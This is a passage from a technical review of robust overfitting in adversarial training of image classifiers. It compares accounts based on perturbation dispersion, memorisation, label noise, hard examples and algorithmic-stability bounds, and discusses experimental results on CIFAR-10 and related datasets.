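Cause and effect could also run in the opposite direction, with the saved network's overfitting by itself raising the new network's error. By the end of training, the saved network resists nearly every attack on its own training images, so the perturbed training set consists mostly of failed attacks. On test images the attack often succeeds, possibly by adding features of a wrong class. The new network is therefore trained mostly on failed attacks but tested on many successful ones.

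Tian and Mao treat the two perturbed sets as independent samples from one distribution. Strictly, this requires that the saved network was not trained on the images in either set, but theirs was trained on the images in one of them. Using half of the training images for adversarial training and the other half for the new network would remove this problem. If the error still rose between checkpoints 80 and 120, the perturbations themselves would be the more likely reason.

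### Local dispersion

To explain why the perturbed data becomes harder to learn, Tian and Mao measure how far apart PGD ends when it starts from different points near the same image. They call this the local dispersion:

$$\tilde\gamma_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\big\|Q_t(x+\rho)-Q_t(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2$$

Here $Q_t(x+\rho)$ is the image that PGD produces against checkpoint $t$ when it starts at $x+\rho$ and stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The offsets $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are independent random draws, uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ in every coordinate. Tian and Mao estimated the average from 250 pairs of starting points per image.

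With $\varepsilon=8$ in units of 1/255, a coordinate that always ends at 8 adds nothing to the total. One that ends at 8 half the time and at −8 the other half adds $\tfrac12\times16^2=128$, the largest possible amount. A coordinate that keeps its random starting value adds about 43.

Dispersion on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images increased during training, along with the new network's error. Over the same period, the perturbations became shorter on average while their directions spread out. (The printed formula for the spread takes the angle between two perturbed images instead of two perturbations, which may be a slip.)

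The one-coordinate example suggests how perturbations can shrink and spread at the same time. If the gradient's sign keeps flipping, the coordinate may never reach the limit, so it moves a shorter distance and its final value still depends on where it started. Tian and Mao conjecture that the network's decision boundary becomes more intricate as it memorises the perturbed training images, which would make such flips more common. They also report cases in which length and dispersion did not move in opposite directions, so dispersion is not simply the inverse of length.

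Dispersion measures the effect of a random start, but their training attack, as they define it, starts at the clean image and has no random draw. Their networks still overfitted, so robust overfitting does not require random-start noise. The growing dispersion describes what PGD would do from other starting points, which were not used in training.

The random starts enter through the theory. Tian and Mao assume that each real image is a hidden "robust anchor" plus a small random offset. Two images with the same anchor might then land in the training set and the test set. If PGD moves them in different directions, learning the first is less help with the second. For a loss bounded by $B$ that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, they prove that the generalisation gap on $m$ perturbed images is, with probability at least $1-\tau$, no more than

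$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\tilde\gamma_t}+\frac{2\beta\sqrt d\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\tau}+1\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Only the first term depends on dispersion. Since a coordinate can add at most $2\varepsilon^2$ to $\tilde\gamma_t$, the first term is never more than $\sqrt2$ times the second. With $\beta$ and $B$ fixed, even a change from no dispersion to the maximum would raise the whole bound by a factor of less than 2.42. The new network's error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a ceiling, but the bound can't account for most of the rise.

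### Networks can memorise random labels under attack

If the intricate boundary comes from memorisation, the network must be able to memorise the whole region around an image as well as the image itself. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tested this with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. The experiment used a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD at radius 8/255.

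PGD training failed to converge on the random labels. TRADES, whose loss also has a term for the clean images, reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the clean and the perturbed training images. The same contrast appeared on other datasets and networks. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why PGD training failed, since the same kind of network can fit arbitrary labels and still predict them under a PGD attack. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout had little effect on TRADES's ability to fit the random labels.

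During about the first 25 epochs, TRADES raised accuracy on the clean images while accuracy under attack stayed flat, so the network memorised the images first and the regions around them afterwards. PGD training does not use clean images. Adding a clean loss and gradually shifting the weight from it to the PGD loss allowed PGD training to fit the random labels too, which changes to the network, the optimiser, the radius and the number of attack steps had not done.

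*Exploring Memorization* traces the failure to unstable gradients. Write $g_i$ for the weight gradient on a perturbed image at weights $\theta_i$, and $\bar g_i$ for the gradient on the clean image. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the input, then

$$\|g_1-g_2\|\le\|\bar g_1-\bar g_2\|+2\varepsilon K$$

When two sets of weights are almost the same, the first term on the right nearly vanishes but the second remains. A tiny change in the weights can move the adversarial example to a different part of the allowed region, which changes the gradient abruptly. Measurements near the initial weights showed that the gradient changed abruptly in PGD training and much more smoothly in TRADES.

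Two PGD runs on identical weights but with different seeds can also produce perturbations at opposite ends of the region, so their gradients can differ by up to $2\varepsilon K$. Random starts may therefore have contributed to the instability, but the experiments do not separate their effect from that of changing weights. Whatever its source, the instability hindered memorisation, which is the opposite of what one would expect if generation noise caused robust overfitting.

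Completely random labels are an extreme case. PGD training fits the true labels without difficulty, but when some labels were random, the generalisation gap grew steadily with their share until training stopped converging. *Exploring Memorization* suggests that something similar happens with ordinary data, because some perturbed images lie so close to the decision boundary that a fully confident label is wrong for them.

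### Perturbed images that no longer match their labels

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) develops this idea into a full account of robust overfitting. An attack makes an image look less like its own class, at least to the network, but the training program keeps the original label. Suppose a perturbation lowers the true probability of "cat" from 100% to 90%. Among many such images, one in ten should have another label, but all of them are labelled "cat", so even slight ambiguity in every image could act like 10% label noise.

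For an idealised attacker that knows the true class probabilities and takes one gradient step, they prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$:

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-q)}{2L}\;-\;\tfrac14\,\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $q$ is the data quality, the average true probability of the given label on clean images. $L$ limits how fast the probability of the given class can change, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ limit its curvature from below and above, and $N$ is the number of images. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guaranteed label noise increases as data quality falls and, as long as the second term stays small, as the radius grows. But if the clean images are unambiguous, $q$ equals 1, so the first term vanishes and the theorem no longer guarantees any label noise.

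For real networks, Dong and colleagues use the trained network's predictions to estimate the true class probabilities. To guarantee the estimate's accuracy, they divide the training images into small neighbourhoods. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the guarantee is informative only if an average neighbourhood holds more than 18 images, and larger neighbourhoods make the estimate worse. Small neighbourhoods of varied photographs seem unlikely to hold that many. People also see little difference in an image after a perturbation of 8/255, so most labels are still correct in the everyday sense.

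Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once against an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted at large radii such as 16/255. It did not overfit when trained on the unperturbed images, or on images with Gaussian noise, even at 80/255. Changing the input is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and the change apparently has to be aimed at the label.

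In further runs with PGD training, overfitting shrank as the radius shrank, and it also depended on data quality. The high-quality data were the images for which an ensemble of networks gave the labelled class the highest probability.

When training continued for much longer at a fixed learning rate, a fairly large network's robust test error fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, while a small network improved throughout. The large network's pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, and in ordinary training it often requires substantial label noise. The pattern suggests that robust overfitting is the middle part of a longer curve that most runs are too short to complete.

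Unlike generation noise, label noise of this kind increases as the attack improves. An exact search with no random start would remove all generation noise, but it would create the most label noise because it would push each image as far as possible from its own class. Stopping the search early would increase generation noise and reduce label noise. Friendly training's gain in clean accuracy would fit the label-noise explanation, although a weaker attack could also raise clean accuracy for other reasons.

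### Hard examples

If ambiguous images cause the trouble, we should be able to find them. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rank the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassifies them during training, and call the highest-ranked images "hard examples".

They argue that an attack makes hard examples disproportionately harder. In a simple two-class logistic model, the training gradient for an image is roughly proportional to $\sigma(-s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is the score by which the model favours the correct class. An easy image with $s=4$ gives 0.02, and a hard one with $s=1$ gives 0.27. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises these values to 0.05 and 0.50, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45 and the hard image changes the weights much more than before.

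In a PGD-trained network, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to climb when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Robust test accuracy started to fall rapidly at the same time. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images hardly changed, so the images the network began to fit at that stage were mostly hard ones.

Lee and colleagues then trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on those 5,000 images was up to 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. When they held out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack. The 0% is partly expected, because the ranking selects images that networks tend to get wrong. The rise to nearly 100% when the hardest images are included in training is better evidence of memorisation, since a network trained only on the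 other 45,000 classified none of them correctly under attack.

In ordinary training, a network learns almost as well from hard examples as from easy ones, but the attack in adversarial training removes most of what it can learn from the hard ones. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, compared with 78.46% for the 10,000 easiest. With PGD training at 8/255, the hard images gave only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% for the easy ones.

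Removing the 10,000 hardest images from PGD training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. An experiment with 5,000 images shows more clearly what the hard ones contribute. These are the accuracies at the end of training:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean | PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
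|---|---|---|---|
| Keep with true labels | 86.82% | 50.25% | 46.07% |
| Keep with random labels | 82.31% | 49.32% | 45.67% |
| Remove | 85.99% | 52.36% | 48.81% |

Adaptive auto attack is a strong test attack that adapts its random starts. Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but lowered robust accuracy under this attack by only 0.4 points. The network evidently learned something from the true labels of these images, but almost nothing that helped it resist attacks on new images.

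Removing the 5,000 hardest images raised the final score by 2.7 points. In the 10,000-image comparison, the network trained on all the data scored 51.80% under the same attack, apparently at its best checkpoint. If the two set-ups are comparable, the 5,000 images account for about half of the loss from overfitting. That share is only a rough guess, because the figures come with no spread across seeds.

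Lee and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy. The proof assumes that hard images have no robust features, only fragile ones and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable only during training. This assumption already implies most of the conclusion, so the main evidence comes from the experiments.

Although the paper is recent, the training methods it compares against date from 2019 to 2021, and the newest work it cites is from 2022. It therefore gives good evidence about standard PGD training and TRADES, but doesn't establish that hard examples do the same harm in the strongest training recipes of 2025 and 2026.

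### Whether the accounts conflict

*Exploring Memorization* attributes robust overfitting to fitting perturbed images with a large loss, while Yu and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, attribute it to images with a small loss and remove some of them during training. Hameed and Buesser pointed out this apparent contradiction, and Tian and Mao repeat their observation.

The two findings may concern the same images at different times. A hard image has a large loss for the first 100 epochs or so and a small one after the network has memorised it. Ranking images by loss over the early epochs would put it in the large-loss group, and ranking them by current loss late in training could put it in the small-loss group. Images that are always easy are unlikely to be the cause, since Lee and colleagues found that removing them made the network less robust. Tracking each image's loss through the drop in the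 learning rate would show whether the groups overlap.

The label-noise and hard-example accounts are even more similar. Dong and colleagues kept the images that were clearest according to an ensemble, and Lee and colleagues removed the ones that were hardest for a network. Both procedures probably discard many of the same images, and both accounts predict that overfitting will get worse at larger radii, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts.

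The random-label run is harder for the label-noise account to explain. Giving random labels to 5,000 of the 50,000 images makes about 9% of the training labels wrong, since one in ten random labels is right by chance. If wrong labels drive robust overfitting, that much extra noise should do visible damage. It did when Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the easiest images, but random labels on hard images had only a small effect. The label-noise account can explain that small effect only if the attack had already made the hard images' true labels nearly worthless for learning robustness. Memorisation is a simpler explanation, because a network that stores an image individually can store any label with it.

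Tian and Mao's findings could follow from either account. If the network bends its boundary around images it can't otherwise fit, whether because their labels no longer match or because they are unusual, PGD will find more varied perturbations nearby. Dispersion would then be a result of memorisation. To show that it also causes overfitting, an experiment would have to change the dispersion of the training perturbations while keeping their length, loss and the images the same.

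## Stability theory and the accuracy of the attack

Local dispersion measures how far PGD's result moves when its starting point changes. Stability theory applies a similar test to the whole training run, measuring how far the trained network moves when one training example changes.

Suppose we train a network, replace one training image with a fresh one from the same distribution, and train again with the same random seeds. The removed image is effectively a test image for the second network, so the difference between the two networks' losses on it is a sample of the generalisation gap. The average of this difference over all such replacements is the expected gap. Training is uniformly stable if replacing one example never changes the expected loss on any input by more than some $\rho$, and the expected gap is then at most $\rho$. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002,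 and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) still builds on it.

Suppose ordinary training makes $T$ weight updates with learning rate $r$, each using one of the $n$ training examples at random. Assume that the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance in the weights. With probability $1/n$, an update uses the replaced example and can push the weights of the two runs apart by up to $2rG$. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and if the loss is smooth and convex and $r$ is small, the update doesn't increase the distance between their weights. After $T$ updates, the weights are on average at most $2rGT/n$ apart, so the generalisation gap is at most $2rG^2T/n$.

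### Kinks in the adversarial loss

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) argues that the stability argument for smooth losses fails under attack, because taking the maximum over perturbations can put kinks in a smooth loss. For example, suppose a regression model with one weight predicts $\theta x$, the loss is $(\theta x-y)^2$, the training example has $x=y=1$, and the attack may move $x$ by up to 0.5. If $\theta$ is just below 1, the prediction is slightly too low, so the best attack lowers $x$ to 0.5. If $\theta$ is just above 1, the prediction is slightly too high, so the best attack raises $x$ to 1.5. The gradient of the adversarial loss therefore jumps from −0.5 to 1.5 as $\theta$ passes 1, although the clean loss is smooth there.

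If two runs have weights 0.999 and 1.001, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about 1.049 and 0.851. The distance between the runs is then about 100 times as large, even though both used the same example.

Xing and colleagues identify two situations in which kinks matter. In the first, certain weights cause kinks whatever the data, such as weights near zero in linear regression. In the second, kinks appear when the model fits an example almost perfectly, because the loss is then nearly flat around that example and no attack direction is clearly better than another.

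For convex losses, they adapt an earlier result on non-smooth training to show that the two runs end at most about

$$Gr\sqrt{T}+\frac{GrT}{n}$$

apart, up to a constant factor. Unlike the bound for ordinary training, this one has a term that doesn't shrink with more data. They also construct a smooth clean loss for which adversarial training really does drift apart at this rate once $T$ is at least $n$. One way to make both the training error and the bound small is to take $n^2$ updates at a learning rate of $n^{-3/2}$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that means 50,000 epochs of single-image updates at a learning rate of about $9\times10^{-8}$, and they call such a choice impractical.

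An inexact attack adds another term, $\Gamma\Delta rT$, to the bound. Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the perturbation the search finds and the nearest true maximiser, and $\Gamma$ is the most that the weight gradient can change per unit of movement in the input. This term doesn't shrink with more data either, but a more accurate attack reduces $\Delta$ and so tightens the bound.

Their evidence that attack accuracy has a real effect is weaker. In simulated linear regressions, they added random errors to the exact attack and repeated each setting 100 times. The average gap rose from 0.0854 to 0.0877 at one radius and from 0.0631 to 0.0681 at another, but its standard deviation was 0.18 to 0.20, so neither rise is convincing. On CIFAR-10, they compared a single-step attack with 5-step PGD and found that the gap could be much larger with the single-step attack at similar training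 accuracy. However, they tested each network only against the attack used to train it, and they varied the radius to reach similar training accuracy.

### Noise added before the attack

To keep training away from the kinks, Xing and colleagues propose injecting noise. Each update has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every weight and to every coordinate of the training input.
2. Compute the attack on the noisy input, against the noisy weights.
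3. Compute the weight gradient at the noisy weights, on the attacked input.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights.

The noise is therefore added before the attack and is separate from any error in the search. It moves the region being searched, whereas a random start only changes where the search begins within a fixed region. The input noise resembles the noise in N-FGSM, but N-FGSM adds no noise to the weights.

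In the regression example, suppose we draw random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and add the same draw to the weights of both runs. The kink then falls between the two noisy weights less than 1% of the time. The rest of the time, both runs get nearly the same gradient.

Xing and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs and a small enough learning rate. The attack-error term stays in the new bound, so the noise doesn't remove the error from a poor search. Their main results are for attacks with a Euclidean limit. With the ℓ∞ limit used for most of the networks discussed so far, the adversarial loss for linear regression has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, so they expect worse stability.

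They also tested noise on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting. They added random noise to the weights but replaced the Gaussian noise on the images with ordinary data augmentation (random crops and flips). The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Weight noise | Augmentation | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | no | no | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
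| Standard, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | no | yes | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Standard, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | yes | yes | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
| TRADES, Euclidean radius 0.5 | no | no | 91.4 | 51.6 | 39.9 |
| TRADES, Euclidean radius 0.5 | no | yes | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| TRADES, Euclidean radius 0.5 | yes | yes | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

In standard training, augmentation reduced the gap by 24 points without improving test accuracy, because it only made the training images harder to fit. Weight noise raised test accuracy by 1.5 points in standard training and 4.5 points in TRADES. These are useful gains, but the experiment didn't vary random starts, so it can't show whether they help.

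### A bound that depends on the radius

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that Xing and colleagues' bound is the same for every perturbation radius. At a radius near zero, adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training and should generalise about as well.

They therefore use a weaker form of smoothness. A loss is $\eta$-approximately smooth if, for some constant $\beta$, its gradients at any two sets of weights satisfy

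$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\|\le\beta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\eta$$

The constant $\eta$ allows for a jump. Two perturbed copies of the same image are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in the attack's own norm, so if the clean loss is smooth, the adversarial loss satisfies this with $\eta=2\Gamma\varepsilon$. (*Exploring Memorization* used essentially the same inequality to explain unstable gradients.) For a convex loss and a constant learning rate, the expected gap is then at most

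$$G\Big(\eta+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)rT$$

With ten times as much data, the second term is ten times smaller but the first is unchanged. At radius zero, the first term is zero and the bound reduces to the one for ordinary training.

Xiao and colleagues use this to explain robust overfitting. The excess test loss is at most the gap plus the error left by incomplete training, and their bound on that error contains a term proportional to $1/(rT)$. The total bound therefore falls and then rises as training continues. Where the $\eta$ term dominates, the best stopping time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so quadrupling the radius should halve that time. They trained networks at a fixed learning rate with radii from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy declined faster at larger radii. This result fits the bound, but the label-noise and hard-example accounts also predict more overfitting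 at larger radii.

More recent work still relies on these ideas. *PRBench* (2025) uses approximate smoothness in its stability analysis. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study decentralised training with convex losses. Their bound also grows with the perturbation strength and the number of training steps. They tested it on logistic regression, so it is unclear how well it describes deep networks.

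Xiao and colleagues also give a version for inexact attacks, which replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon+\Delta$. They conclude that training with weak attacks generalises worse, but the extra term seems unnecessary. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) points out that any perturbation inside the allowed region satisfies the smoothness inequality with the same $\eta$, so the inequality is the same for good and bad attacks.

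### Expansiveness

Tian and Mao wanted a bound that depends on the attack itself. Let $\pi(x,y,\theta)$ be the perturbed image that the training attack produces against weights $\theta$. They define its expansiveness as

$$q_c(\pi)=\sup_{(x,y)}\;\sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c}\frac{\|\pi(x,y,\theta)-\pi(x,y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}$$

This is the furthest the perturbed image can move per unit change in the weights. The threshold $c$ excludes pairs of almost identical weights, for which the ratio could be infinite if the attack jumps.

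Suppose two runs have weights 0.01 apart and the expansiveness is 5. Their perturbed copies of the same image can be 0.05 apart. If $\Gamma=2$, this changes the weight gradient by up to 0.1, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it pushes the weights up to 0.01 further apart. The attack alone can therefore double the distance between the runs in one update. If $D_t$ is the expected distance after $t$ updates, the general rule is

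$$D_{t+1}\le(1+r\beta+r\Gamma q)\,D_t+\frac{2rG}{n}$$

where $q$ is the expansiveness of the training attack. The last term comes from the replaced example, and the factor in front of $D_t$ magnifies every difference that already exists. For learning rates up to $1/\beta$, repeated use of the rule gives

$$D_T\le\frac{2G}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{q\Gamma}{\beta}\Big)^t$$

For a fixed number of updates $T$, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but it grows extremely fast with $T$. Even without an attack, the sum exceeds 50,000 after 15 updates, and a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 takes about 78,000 updates. The factor is smaller for convex losses or lower learning rates. For deep networks, the bound is more useful for explaining how an attack magnifies differences than for estimating the gap.

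It remains to find the expansiveness of PGD. Tian and Mao start the search at the clean image and allow any function of the gradient in place of the sign. Let $a$ be the steepest slope of that function and $\alpha$ the attack's step size. In one attack step, a difference between the weights moves the two perturbed images apart by up to $\nu$ times that difference, and any distance already between the images grows by a factor of at most $\mu$:

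$$\nu=\alpha aM,\qquad \mu=1+\alpha aN$$

$M$ and $N$ are the most that the input gradient can change per unit of movement in the weights and in the image, respectively. Projection onto the allowed region never moves two points further apart. After $K$ steps, the expansiveness is therefore at most

$$\nu\,(1+\mu+\mu^2+\dots+\mu^{K-1})$$

With $\mu=1.1$, this is $\nu$ for one step, $3.3\nu$ for three and about $15.9\nu$ for ten. Much of the increase comes from the attack's total length. Since $\nu$ is proportional to the step size, a single step ten times as long would give $10\nu$. The rest comes from splitting that step into ten, because each step builds on the differences left by the one before.

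A random start need not change this bound. Stability analysis compares two training runs, which can share the same random draws, so their searches still begin at the same point. The bound depends on how the search responds to the weights, not on how varied the starting points are.

### Why the sign function breaks the argument

Ordinary PGD applies the sign function to the gradient, and the sign function has no finite slope at zero. If a tiny change in the weights turns a gradient coordinate from 0.0001 into −0.0001, the next PGD step moves the corresponding input coordinate by $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. No finite $a$ covers this case, so the geometric sum gives no bound.

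Only the size of the allowed region then limits the movement. Two perturbed copies of an image can't be further apart than opposite corners, a distance of $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this is

$$2\times\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx3.48$$

When the test attack is sign-based PGD, Tian and Mao's bound on the gap approaches a constant, which can be as large as this distance times the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the image. If the loss can change by 1 per unit, the bound can be as high as 3.48, which is more than the cross-entropy loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

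This bound also gets worse as the two runs get closer together. If they always ended with identical weights, replacing an example would have no effect and the true gap would be zero, yet the bound would take its largest value. The reason is that the proof assumes the worst possible jump whenever the weights are closer than $c$. Tian and Mao see a tension here between stability, the radius and the input dimension, but much of it may come from the proof. (Some dependence on dimension may be hard to avoid, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a result that bounds on robust generalisation depend on the dimension unless the problem has extra structure.)

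### Experiments that replace the sign function

Tian and Mao trained networks on attacks that used $\tanh(\gamma g)$ in place of the sign of each gradient coordinate $g$. The slope of this function at zero is $\gamma$, so a small $\gamma$ gives a smooth attack, and a very large $\gamma$ makes the function almost identical to the sign. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using attacks with 10 steps of size 2/255 and radius 8/255. They plot most of the results without giving exact figures.

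Lowering $\gamma$ narrowed the gap between training and test error on clean images, under the smooth attack, and under sign-based PGD. With $\gamma=10^5$, test error under the training attack began to rise after the first learning rate cut, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but with $\gamma=10$ it did not. Clean test error was also lower at small $\gamma$. The trends were similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

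Networks trained with small $\gamma$ had small gaps but were less robust, and often failed under sign-based PGD even on their own training images. Training with the raw gradient, without sign or tanh, also gave small gaps and high error under sign-based PGD. The gaps were small because these networks did badly on both training and test images.

The smooth attacks may also have been much weaker. If a gradient coordinate is 0.001 and $\gamma=10$, the tanh is about 0.01, so ten steps of 2/255 move the pixel value by only about 0.2/255. Training on such small perturbations would resemble training on clean images. That could explain both the small gaps and the poor robustness, even if smoothness itself had no effect.

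In a second set of experiments, Tian and Mao replaced the sign function with a family of attack directions indexed by $p$. The choice $p=\infty$ gives the sign function, $p=2$ gives the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and $p=1$ changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. Larger values of $p$ tended to give larger gaps, and nearly every attack with $p\ge1.3$ gave a gap of more than 30 points. Training with $p=1$ generalised well.

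The strength of the attack varies here too. An attack with $p=1$ can change at most ten of the 3,072 coordinates in ten steps, so its good generalisation is unsurprising. For $p=2$, the step-size rule makes each step about half as long as a sign step, yet the network still overfitted. Isolating the effect of smoothness would require comparing smooth and sign-based attacks with equal perturbation lengths and similar losses.

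### Accurate attacks and short attacks

Accurate attacks do better under Xing and colleagues' bound, while attacks with fewer steps do better under Tian and Mao's geometric sum. The first result concerns accuracy, which is the distance from the best perturbation at one set of weights, and the second concerns expansiveness, which is how far the perturbation moves between two sets of weights.

A less accurate attack isn't necessarily less stable. An attack that does nothing is as inaccurate as an attack can be, but its expansiveness is zero because it always returns the clean image. Training with it is ordinary training, which is stable for a smooth convex loss. Xing and colleagues' bound is still large in this case, because their proof allows the attack errors in the two runs to point in opposite directions. An exact attack can also be unstable. In the one-weight regression, the exact attack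 jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 as the weight crosses 1.

An attack can be both accurate and stable if the loss is strongly concave in the input, so that it has a single peak. A small raw-gradient step then brings two nearby perturbed images closer, and $\mu$ can be replaced by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the expansiveness is at most about $6.5\nu$ after ten steps and at most $10\nu$ however long the search runs, while the search approaches the exact maximiser. The repeated searches of Mądry and colleagues showed that real networks lack this property. For these networks, a longer search may find a higher loss without making the perturbation less sensitive to the weights.

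Accuracy is more clearly useful in the test attack. As Xiao and colleagues note, the exact maximum loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of change in the weights, even if the maximiser jumps. If a test attack always came within 0.1 of the maximum loss, its inaccuracy would add at most 0.1 to the stability bound, and the term with $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ would be unnecessary. So the assumptions support using accurate attacks for testing but don't establish that accurate attacks make training more stable.

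Xing and colleagues also recommend fewer weight updates, because their bound for non-convex losses grows with the number of updates, $T$. This supports stopping training early, but doesn't bear on how many steps each attack should take.

None of this shows which attack has the smaller gap in practice. The true gap may be far below its upper bound, so the attack with the larger bound could still generalise better. Tian and Mao name this as their main limitation. Lower bounds would be more informative, but those from Xing and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues apply to specially constructed losses, and they bound the distance between weights rather than the gap. Two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a simple bound on weight distance isn't useful for neural networks.

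### Free adversarial training

*Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) applies stability theory to free training, which updates the weights during the attack. The paper's version starts each batch from a fresh random perturbation, then updates the perturbation and the weights together $m$ times, each time using a single backward pass for both.

For non-convex losses and a decreasing learning rate, their bounds grow with $T$ and $n$ as follows:

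$$\text{standard: }\Big(\frac{T}{n}\Big)^{\lambda/(\lambda+1)}\qquad\qquad\text{free: }\frac{T^{\lambda'/(\lambda'+1)}}{n}$$

If the number of updates grows in proportion to the data, the standard bound stays constant while the free one shrinks. However, the constant $\lambda'$ can be enormous. It contains the factor

$$(1+\beta c/m+\alpha\varepsilon\psi\beta)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ now sets the learning rate and $1/\psi$ is the smallest input gradient that occurs in training. Cheng and colleagues measured gradients down to about 0.001, so $\psi$ is about 1,000. For illustration, take $\beta=c=1$, $m=4$ and their Euclidean setting of $\alpha=\varepsilon=128/255$. Then $\lambda'$ is about 16 million, and with $T=n=50{,}000$ the factor that should shrink with more data is less than one part in a million below 1.

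The difference between the bounds also doesn't depend on simultaneous updates. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of the same improved form for single-step training with a random start, which finishes its attack before it updates the weights. For both methods they assume that the input gradient never gets close to zero, which makes each attack step smooth, but they analyse the standard attack as an exact maximiser that may jump across the whole region.

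Free training did have a much smaller gap in their experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and matched the number of weight updates, so free training with $m=8$ ran for 25 epochs instead of 200. Robust accuracy under PGD was as follows.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 94.8% | 42.9% | 51.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
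| Random start, one step | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

Most of the reduction in the generalisation gap comes from lower accuracy on the training images. The gap for free training with $m=4$ was 34 points smaller than that of 10-step PGD, but its test accuracy was only 2.6 points higher. The PGD networks also seem to have trained well past their best point. In Rice and colleagues' run, stopping early would have kept robust accuracy about 8 points higher, so a PGD network with early stopping might match or beat the networks from free training.

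The number of PGD steps made almost no difference to the gap. With $\mu=1.1$, the geometric sum would give $9.5\nu$ for 7 steps and $15.9\nu$ for 10, but the measured gaps were 51.9 and 51.4 points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover the sign function, but it doesn't support the idea that training with slightly shorter attacks improves generalisation. Friendly training at the same radius also left the gap nearly unchanged, at 50.6 points.

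Free training kept its advantage under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and under attacks computed for other networks. Its test accuracy is therefore probably not due only to gradients that mislead PGD.

Cheng and colleagues also combined free training with TRADES and ran five trials. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but robust test accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary TRADES. With a Euclidean limit of 128/255, the gap fell from 32.8 to 15.2 points and robust test accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2%.

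## Theories of how networks fit spurious features in perturbations

Stability bounds limit how much a network can depend on any one training example, but they don't describe what the network learns from it. To study this, theorists use synthetic data in which every part of an input has a known role. Each input combines a signal shared by its whole class with random noise that differs in every example. This noise is in the image before any attack, so it is not generation noise.

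### Fitting training points through their noise

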